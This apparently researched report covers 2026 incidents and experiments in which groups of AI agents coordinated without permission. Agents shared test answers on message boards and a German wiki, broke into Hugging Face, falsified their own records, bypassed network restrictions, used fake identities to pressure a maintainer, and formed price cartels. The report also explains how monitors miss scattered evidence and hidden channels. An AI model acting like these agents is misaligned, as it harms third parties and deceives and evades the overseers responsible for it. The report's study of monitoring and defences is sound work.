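At first, agents coordinated only rarely, and partly by accident. An agent would write a note in some shared system, often as a memory aid or to see how the system worked. Another agent would find the note and sometimes infer that others were present and that it could reach them there. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In an example OpenAI made up, an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

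Training was also rewarding other kinds of overreach. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface didn't allow it to set one. The agent explored the system, gained administrator control, used it to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

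The company also reviewed the reasoning from one such run to count how often agents had communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during the run, but more serious cases, such as passing other agents data they were not meant to have, rose sharply. These cases were rare enough that the increase barely changed the total, so counting incidents alone would have missed it.

OpenAI's account is plausible, but it rests on reading the models' reasoning afterwards. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether the habit still appeared. Anthropic has come closer to this kind of test, though for a different bad behaviour. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile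 agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training.

If training for teamwork is the main cause of the coordination, a developer can try to change that training, for instance by including tasks in which agents should leave one another alone. Anderson would be more worried if the models had learned a general strategy of seeking out other agents because it raises their scores, since that behavior could return wherever help is useful. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork too.

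Teamwork training may also explain why the agents deferred to one another. A helper agent learns to do what the coordinating agent asks, and according to Anderson, OpenAI believes this played an important part in the deference. An agent with that habit might well treat a peer's message as an instruction, as one did in July when another agent with no authority posted the word GO.

### How a goal or habit spreads

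All instances of a model share what it learned in training. A goal or habit can also spread from a few instances to others while they are running, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads during a task, and a message from another agent can influence it much as an operator's instruction can.

Agents can also start misbehaving in the same way without contacting one another, because they encounter the same material. Many agents at an AI company may work in one large codebase, and agents everywhere visit the same popular websites. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to all of them. It could be a trap planted by an attacker or an idea that happens to catch on. The material may also be on a site that the operator doesn't own. For example, Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an incident in mid-June in which agents drew on one another's work through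 a German website to cheat on their tasks.

There is some evidence that operators can currently stop this kind of spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and found the risk easy to reduce. Anderson suggests that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to reproduce realistic spread in an experiment, since the ideas that researchers choose may not be the ones that would catch on in a large group. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a case that is harder to detect, in which a trait passes through associations hidden in text that looks unrelated to it, so a filter that searches for suspicious messages would find little.

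The spread of misaligned values becomes a bigger worry if agents have a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in its long-term memory that makes later instances care more about the issue. Those instances may add more notes, until the concern is strong enough to motivate an attempt to take control of the company, for example by secretly tampering with the data used to train future models.

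The argument is that some values are more likely than others to be passed on. An instance whose goal is to change the world over many years has a reason to influence later instances, because they could carry on the work, while an instance whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet does not. Such long-term goals could therefore become common even if they were very rare at first. Tests before release might miss them, because the developer can't reproduce the notes that will build up over months of use.

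Redwood Research called this risk speculative when it made the argument, since nobody had yet seen a clear example. A reader of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objected that selection among notes in a memory is probably weaker than selection in training, so if training hasn't produced a desire for power, note-taking probably won't either. The reader thought developers should instead expect the spread of faults already seen in training, such as sloppy work or cheating. The July incident looks more like what this reader expected, since the agents spread a way of cheating that training had already encouraged. But the board passed information from older agents to newer ones, so it worked as a crude long-term memory that nobody had planned.

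### Turning together without a plot

Anderson argues that a group of AI agents can be dangerous even if none of them is scheming. In many accounts of AI takeover, a scheming model has the same hidden goal in everything it does and waits for a good moment to act on it. But an agent may also have a goal only in a particular context. For instance, it may be desperate to pass an impossible test but behave well on its next task. If the same context affects many instances in the same way, they can turn against their operator together, although none of them planned it or was waiting for a signal. At worst, Anderson says, every agent working in an AI company's shared code might try to take over at the same time.

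This would undermine a common argument for a model's safety. A developer may correctly conclude from good evidence that its model has no consistent hidden goal, but still know little about what a thousand instances would do in a situation that nobody tested. Anderson also recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because whatever turns the agents against their operators could also turn a monitor built on the same model.

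Anderson concedes that failures of this kind are less dangerous than a group of schemers, which could prepare in secret and choose when to act. The evidence from July is also weaker than it looks, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Their peers may only have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. This might also explain why there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group.

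Selection of this kind doesn't explain everything, though. The agents on the board were self-selected from the start, yet most joined the attack only after its first successes. They may have joined because others had, or each may have seen that the attack had become promising and decided independently to join. Some agents mentioned their peers in their reasoning, which supports the first explanation, but both probably contributed.

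### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, partly because of which agents join. An agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone, while one with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill or access than it has, so it looks for help. As models improve, they will get stuck on fewer modest tasks, and the agents still looking for help will increasingly be those with ambitious goals.

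Goals may also change once a group exists. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals should spread further because they give an agent more reason to recruit others. Finally, an operator that shuts down the groups it finds will leave behind those that are best at hiding and most determined to continue. OpenAI wiped the first message board in July without recognising what it was, and agents soon built another.

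The July incident gives this argument mixed support, as Anderson acknowledges. The agents looked for one another mainly because they were stuck, but the group kept its modest goal of passing a test. Only the scale of its methods grew, from notes about a missing file to a break-in at another company. Nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones. The argument about who joins also has a weakness, because an agent with an impossible task will get stuck however capable it is and however modest its goal. As long as developers keep setting impossible tasks by mistake, agents with modest goals will also keep forming groups.

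The core of the argument loosely follows a post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen, *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk* (2026). If the reasoning is right, a takeover attempt could begin with a few agents that joined forces for some minor reason, in a group whose goals then grew, even if none of them wanted power when their developers released them. That would require several of the tendencies above to be strong. So far there is evidence that agents readily form groups, but not that their goals then grow.

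Future models may also learn from what earlier groups did. Accounts of the July incident will almost certainly end up in the training data for new models, and at least some OpenAI models had contact with the group during their training. Anderson doesn't expect a single incident to have much effect. But if such incidents keep happening, each generation of models could become a little more inclined to form groups than the one before.

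## Why is a group of agents harder to monitor than one?

Most monitors judge one agent at a time by reading its record. With a group, the evidence may be spread over hundreds of records, none of them bad enough on its own to raise an alarm. A group also produces far more than people can read, and its members may communicate in places nobody watches. Adding monitors helps less if they all miss the same things. When many agents do the same thing, it is often unclear whether they arranged it. OpenAI ran into most of these problems in the summer of 2026. Its staff investigated alerts about its agents on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued after both.

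### Evidence scattered over many records

Suppose an agent opens a file it didn't need, and suppose misbehaving agents do this 1.5 times as often as innocent ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the agent is misbehaving by 1.5. If those odds were 1 to 10,000 before, they are now 1.5 to 10,000, which is too low for any sensible operator to act on.

Suppose that 20 agents' records each contain a clue of this strength, all pointing to the same scheme. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,300. Odds of 1 to 10,000 become roughly 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that something is wrong. That chance is high enough to justify an investigation, but a monitor that judges each record separately would never start one.

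The clues have to be independent. If five agents open the file because a sixth mentioned it, there is only one clue. Counting it five times would multiply the odds by 7.6 instead of 1.5, and this kind of error can make an innocent group look guilty.

Somebody also has to know which records to pool. A group of 1,200 agents, about the number that used OpenAI's message board in July, contains 719,400 pairs and about 287 million sets of three. Even if only one harmless pair in 10,000 looked suspicious by chance, comparing all the pairs would produce about 72 false leads.

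People have already exploited this weakness. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage and evaded the company's monitoring by dividing the work among several agents in parts that looked harmless. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitors watching one agent at a time fail when a harmful task is split this way.

An operator can group records by the file, password or server the agents share, which is much less work than comparing every agent with every other. In OpenAI's case, the agents shared a package store. The part that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and about 18.8 million of these were not messages. From a sample of those 18.8 million, METR estimated that over 90% came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks, while fewer than 5%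 looked like ordinary use. By that date, anyone who had read a few dozen entries at random would probably have seen that something was badly wrong, without having to connect any two agents. Working out which agent had done what would still have required the agents' own records.

### Too much to read

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions, and its monitor raises false alarms on 0.1% of them, or 10,000. Checking these at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. If 100 of the actions were harmful and the monitor caught 90 of them, the reviewers would open about 112 alarms for every real one. People who do this all day tend to start closing alarms without checking them carefully.

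The operator can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more harmful actions. A second, more careful check usually works better. Suppose another AI model reads the record surrounding each alarm and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 100 false alarms are left, which one person can review in a day. But if the second model also dismisses a tenth of the real alarms, the system catches 81 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 90.

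Operators can also group alarms that seem to have the same cause, since one broken program can set off thousands. But they may then attribute a real attack to a known, harmless cause. This mistake is especially easy to make during a hacking test, when the agents are supposed to be hacking something.

In one respect, a large group is easier to catch than a small one. Suppose the operator picks 1% of agents at random and reads their records in full. If 1,200 agents are in a scheme, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If only seven are, the chance is about 7%. Random reading is therefore a low-effort defence against something as large as the July board, where a single participant's record would have revealed that the others existed. It would probably miss a single agent that has found a password and not yet shared it.

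### Channels nobody is watching

An operator can read every message that agents send through an official tool, but the July agents had no such tool and found many substitutes. When OpenAI cleaned up the package store on 20 July, it disabled 311 sections that agents had used for messages. METR's investigators worked mainly from one of these sections, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the store in the period they studied. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face, although METR thinks these carried only a small share of the traffic.

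METR found the extra channels by reading the agents' own records. An agent has to act to send a message, even through a channel nobody knew about, so a complete record of its actions will include that step. An operator that keeps good records of what agents write and where therefore doesn't have to guess every possible channel in advance. The records also have to be accurate, and in July some agents were learning to falsify them.

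Investigators can find a message and still not understand it. Many messages on the board were strings of abbreviations. METR noticed that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, perhaps because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. For their first two visits, the investigators thought that a word which kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase. On the third, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the successor that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

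The agents' chains of thought were much easier to follow than their messages. An agent would often work out in fairly plain words what it wanted to say and why, and then post something cryptic. A monitor that reads both has a much better chance of understanding the agents than one that reads only the messages.

Agents could also hide messages deliberately. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research in which language models exchanged secrets inside ordinary-looking text, so an overseer could not detect them. The July agents didn't need to do this, since nobody was reading the board. Anderson suggests that messages could also become unreadable without any intent to hide them. Developers want teams of agents to communicate efficiently, so training may reward short messages, and the agents may develop a shorthand that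 people can't follow.

### Monitors that miss the same things

Adding more monitors can catch harmful cases that a single monitor misses. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of those cases (10% of 10% of 10%).

But they may share a weakness. Suppose that in 20% of cases the three behave as one, so that either all of them catch the problem or all of them miss it. In the other 80% they are independent. The chance that a harmful case gets past every monitor is then:

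c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

Here p is the share of cases that each monitor misses, k is the number of monitors, and c is the share of cases in which they fail or succeed together. With p = 0.1, k = 3 and c = 0.2, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.0008. The total is about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the 0.1% for independent monitors.

Adding monitors would hardly help. With ten instead of three, independent misses would almost disappear, but misses that occur when the monitors behave as one would stay at 2%. Making the monitors less alike would help much more. If they behaved as one in only 5% of cases, three of them would miss about 0.6%.

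Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem. Each one misses 10% of harmful cases whether c is zero or one, so three monitors can all pass their tests and still be little better than one. The developer has to run them on the same cases and count how many all three miss. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, they would all miss about one if they were independent and about 21 in the example above.

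The formula is simplified, and the 20% is only illustrative. In practice, two monitors may share a weakness that the third lacks. The formula also treats cases as independent, which is too optimistic for a group. If one agent happens to find something that every monitor misses and tells the others, they can all do it, so a rare failure can become common.

Monitors may share a weakness because they run on the same model or learned from the same examples. They may also depend on the same log. If an agent has falsified the log, every monitor that reads it will be wrong, even if different companies built them. Anderson's advice to use monitors from a different model family addresses the first weakness but not the second. To address the second, the operator needs monitors that check different evidence, such as one that reads the agents' reasoning and another that measures network traffic. OpenAI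 similarly concluded from the incident that every security goal needs several independent, overlapping controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

### Working together, or only alike?

Suppose two agents give the same strange wrong answer. Agents that had colluded would do this perhaps 90% of the time. Two unrelated systems might do it by chance 1% of the time, so the match would multiply the odds of collusion by 90. But two instances of one model might well make the same mistake 60% of the time without any contact, so for them the match multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Another 20 matches wouldn't add much, because they could all come from the same flaw in the model.

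The most direct test is to rerun the agent on the same task without access to the others. If it still gives the strange answer, collusion isn't needed to explain it. If it stops, contact with the others probably mattered. By repeating this many times, the operator can also measure how often copies agree by chance, which is the 60% in the example. But the original conditions are hard to reproduce. An agent in July might have worked for many hours before it did anything odd, and rerunning thousands of such agents would be expensive.

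Market regulators face a similar problem, since rival firms often charge similar prices for innocent reasons. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators first screen large amounts of data for warning signs, then use those signs to decide where to carry out a detailed audit. In electricity markets, the signs include bids that bunch unusually close together and several producers holding back supply at the same time. The audit is needed because the signs alone don't prove collusion. Some newer screens work even when only some of the bidders are colluding, which would matter for AI too, since only a few percent of the agents in the July experiments joined the board.

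Auditing a group of agents means checking what each one had read before it acted. METR did this for the mailboxes that agents set up on the board. The agent that made the idea popular reasoned that it was introducing a new convention, so it had probably invented the mailbox. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and then reasoned that it would use "this new convention", so it had copied. The mailboxes looked much the same, and METR could distinguish the two cases only because it had the agents' reasoning and a rough time for each action.

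This kind of audit won't catch agents that cooperate without exchanging messages. The operator can instead interfere with one agent and see how the others respond, as the economists did when they forced one of their pricing programs to cut its price.

Even when an operator is certain that agents are coordinating, it has to decide whether the coordination is harmful. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and warn that penalising every form of coordination would make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should. They also point out that a regulator can usually trace a cartel's decision to particular people. With AI agents, it is very hard to say which part of a model's training led its copies to act together, or even whether a slightly altered copy still counts as the same agent.

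### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Testing each agent thoroughly before use may not spare a developer much of this work. The most useful property to test for would be corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. If a group is corrigible, a monitor that notices trouble late can still stop it. However, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves mathematically that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible.

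They built on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which considers a single robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable the switch, unless the person holding it never makes mistakes. If the robot is unsure what people want, it has a reason to keep the switch, because it can learn from the person's decision. Suppose an action is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. If the robot acts without waiting, it gets zero on average. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, it gets 10 half of the time and zero the other half, for an average of 5.

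In the version by Agrawal and colleagues, each agent can act without approval, wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the others have switched themselves off, it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. The definition for a group uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

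In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent thinks its own campaign would probably make a modest profit (0.48 on average) and the other would lose as much.

Each agent prefers to wait if the other has switched itself off, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. Both agents therefore pass the individual test. The table shows what each agent expects when neither switches off, with agent 1's figure first.

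| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected utility from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. That leaves agent 2 with 0.03, which it can raise to 0.10 by launching too. Neither then gains by going back to waiting, since agent 1 would fall to −0.18 and agent 2 to 0.03. Switching off would be even worse for both. So the only equilibrium is for both agents to ignore the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

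Each agent launches its campaign instead of waiting because, if it waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the agent believes would lose money. Launching at least secures part of the budget for its own campaign. Each agent is worried about what the manager and the other agent will do if it holds back, but neither objects to supervision itself.

Corrigibility carries over to the group when the effects of the agents' actions simply add up. In that case, the other agent's choice changes the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount, so an agent that preferred waiting still does. This holds for any number of agents, but even a small interaction between their actions can break it. In one calculation, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5. It expects 0.4, so it waits. If acting together with the other agent adds a bonus of 0.15,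 the total is 0.55, and the agent stops waiting once it expects the other to act.

The example is finely balanced, with a gap of only 0.01 between waiting and launching in the individual test, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' actions. A larger limitation is that their detailed results cover only two agents that choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Communication might help, for instance by letting agents agree to wait, or it might make things worse. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier found, in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, that the outcome also depends on beliefs. They worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the situation, and about how rational people are, to keep asking for supervision.

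This means that testing agents one by one can't establish that the group will accept correction, however good the tests are. A developer has to test them together, in situations where one agent's actions change what the others stand to gain or lose. None of this was measured in real AI models, and it doesn't explain the July incident, in which agents communicated all the time.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

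OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the ExploitGym runs. It had chain-of-thought monitors, but it used them mainly on agents writing code inside the company, not on research runs like these. The warnings it received came from tools that monitor computers and networks.

On 27 June, one of these tools reported that something was probing the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

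When the store failed a week later, responders investigated on 5 July and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response were not yet aware of the message board or of how important the agents' communication was. Yet one team had seen agents using a board around 26 May, and the responders of 27 June had described one. Some staff already knew the crucial fact, but that knowledge was scattered across the company, just as clues are scattered across agents' records.

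Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. The next alert OpenAI reports came on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. Investigators looked into it and realised on 20 July that the attackers were probably OpenAI's own agents. This was nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the first alert.

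OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR looked for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none, even among those working hard to falsify the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why, though one agent seems to have assumed that nobody logged its thoughts.

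However, OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident in detail, and it says hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. A monitor will do well on a case its designers have just examined, so a better test would be a new incident, or an old one they had not seen. The estimate also covers only when staff would have received a page. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. OpenAI has since made its rules for pausing a run stricter, and the benefit of an earlier warning depends heavily on whether people follow those rules.

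### Putting the record back together

The outside investigation shows roughly how much work it takes to understand a group after the event. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and 1.2 million message board entries. They used about $400,000 in computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. That included many repeated analyses, so reading a transcript once would cost less, but routine monitoring of tens of thousands of agents would have to be much cheaper.

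For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The results suggested that most of the activity was missing, and a larger check by OpenAI found that the set covered only about 30%. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators could identify the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. They made one of their most important findings only after receiving this set, which showed that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records.

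The transcripts also didn't record when each action took place, which made it hard to tell which agent had influenced which. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. When they tested this method on known times, it was typically off by about 12 seconds, but by nine hours in the worst case.

No one could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and about 5% of the attackers had been instances of it. METR says it could not have finished in time without AI, but it also lists errors it caught in the agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR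 did not notice any analysis agent lying, but it isn't confident that it would have.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In July, one of the attackers used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the summary seriously misleading. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It replied that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

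## What have other incidents and experiments found?

The July 2026 break-in involved one company and mostly one model, so operators can't judge from it alone how common this behaviour is. Later that month, agents built on another developer's model shared accounts and instructions during a British government test. In September, outside researchers described another group of OpenAI agents that had traded test answers on a public website. Controlled experiments provide better evidence of why agents join in. In those experiments, many agents also worked together badly, and some refused to cheat.

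### Test runs that left things for one another

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times and treated each run as a separate test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

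In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The agents coordinated through the code-sharing website GitHub. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used this material. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent also published the login for its own GitHub account so that other agents could use it. *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, quotes AISI's technical report as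 calling the shared code repository a "message board", the same term people use for the one in OpenAI's package store.

Nobody had asked the agents to collaborate, but AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This closely resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but it can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

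Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included at least one of these actions. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's natural rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort, and later agents could find what earlier ones had left. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. One reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still seems to have decided that the developers it was dealing with were part of the test.

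AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, far faster than OpenAI did. But the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, and discovered the behaviour through unusual network traffic from one agent.

The incident does show that agents running on a different developer's model can start leaving one another messages through a public website, so neither OpenAI's training nor its package store is necessary for this to happen.

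### Thousands of answers on an old wiki

The agents mentioned earlier cheated on their tasks using DSEwiki, a German programming wiki about 25 years old that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. In May and June 2026, AI agents filled it with messages. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers found around 18,000 posts, nearly all on this site, and published them in September as collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

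The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, usually to answer five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes in which it could search and prepare without knowing the next question. OpenAI intended the agents to read the internet but not write to it, but the agents found a way to use their read access to write.

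The agents started by posting useful links on 24 May. On 16 June the number of posts jumped, and agents began to address one another directly, ask for answers and pool results. Some tried to predict which questions they would get. Others impersonated the site's moderators, or built tools to detect when their own runs were about to end. One agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The wiki's administrator had meanwhile begun deleting the agents' pages. One agent noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup where the administrator would reach it late.

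The number of agents that took part is uncertain. The posts carry about 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these names themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). One agent could have used several names, and several agents could have used the same one, so the true number could be higher or lower. Counts of the posts also differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers count about 17,000 on DSEwiki and 18,000 across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

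As in the AISI test, the task included no instruction to collaborate, as noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* stresses. The researchers could read only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their chains of thought, so there is good evidence of what these agents did but much weaker evidence of why.

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had been editing on most days for a month, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and came back only briefly in early July. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reported it, and a spokesperson said it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company classed the incident as misalignment, similar to cases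 it had already disclosed, but did not say when it had learned of it.

The researchers agree that this was probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, but the dates suggest a possible connection. They first saw agents trying to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and other OpenAI agents, working on different tasks, began leaving notes for one another in the company's package store on 12 May. A change in a model or its training could explain why both groups started looking for different places to write at about the same time, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check.

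The wiki also weakens OpenAI's description of the July events as a rare confluence. These agents were looking up facts, not hacking, and at least some of their questions must have been answerable, because they traded answers. Time pressure and a shared place to write seem to have been enough for them to coordinate.

Outsiders learned of this because DSEwiki is public and keeps old versions of its pages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers have since found more sites where agents appear to have gathered. If the agents had used a private service, outsiders might have found nothing. Nolan points out that no US law requires a company to disclose such an incident. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say how many more there are.

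### What Anthropic's agents did when it put them together

In August 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments on groups of agents. Some results suggest that groups can be very capable, while others suggest that they can be very ineffective.

The flaw-hunting swarm described earlier belongs to the first kind. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had separate virtual machines, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and real. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21.

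That comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed 27 million tokens and the independent agents only 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. The group could also search anywhere, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that code. Without them, the group's rate falls to roughly five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, but the group mostly found different ones, so an attacker would gain from using both methods.

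Here the agents could work without waiting for one another. Anthropic also had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where each part depends on the others. All the games were bad. Agents running on two older models wrote and then abandoned hundreds of changes that conflicted with other agents' changes. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's work. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

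Groups were even worse at combining what their members knew. Anthropic had four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17 to 36%. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

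This should reassure an operator a little, because a conspiracy whose members each hold one piece of the plan would have the same problem. But Mythos 5 did much better than the rest, which suggests that better models may soon overcome this weakness.

Agents that failed to pool information still often had the same idea. When 30 agents started work on the game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set topic, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Such habits are harmless until the agents need the same resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without agreeing to do so, they all sent requests constantly, which made the system useless. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

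### Cartels and turf wars

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where they all paid the same wholesale price for the same goods. It told each agent to maximise its own profit and did not tell them to cooperate. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

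Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents could still see a public list of prices, and they matched one another to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and it would fit the earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues that simple pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating. But matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also arrive at the same price if they competed fiercely, though that price would be close to wholesale. Anthropic doesn't report how far above wholesale the prices stayed, which is the figure needed to tell the two apart.

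A human manager given the same instruction to maximise profit would probably assume that price-fixing was off limits, because it is illegal. The agents either didn't make that assumption or didn't act on it.

Agents with opposed goals behaved differently. In the experiment where Claude agents sabotaged one another over a programming language, each run had three instances of the same model, which started with no information about one another. Anthropic based the set-up on a situation it had seen in real use. It gave the agents conflicting goals, but they sabotaged one another without being told to.

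Anthropic ran 120 of these fights for each model, and how they ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most fights either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent had first won by force and then reversed it. Agents arranged truces by leaving notes in files and in the descriptions attached to code changes, although nobody had given them a channel for communicating. Many apologised (one Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly"), cleaned up their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in.

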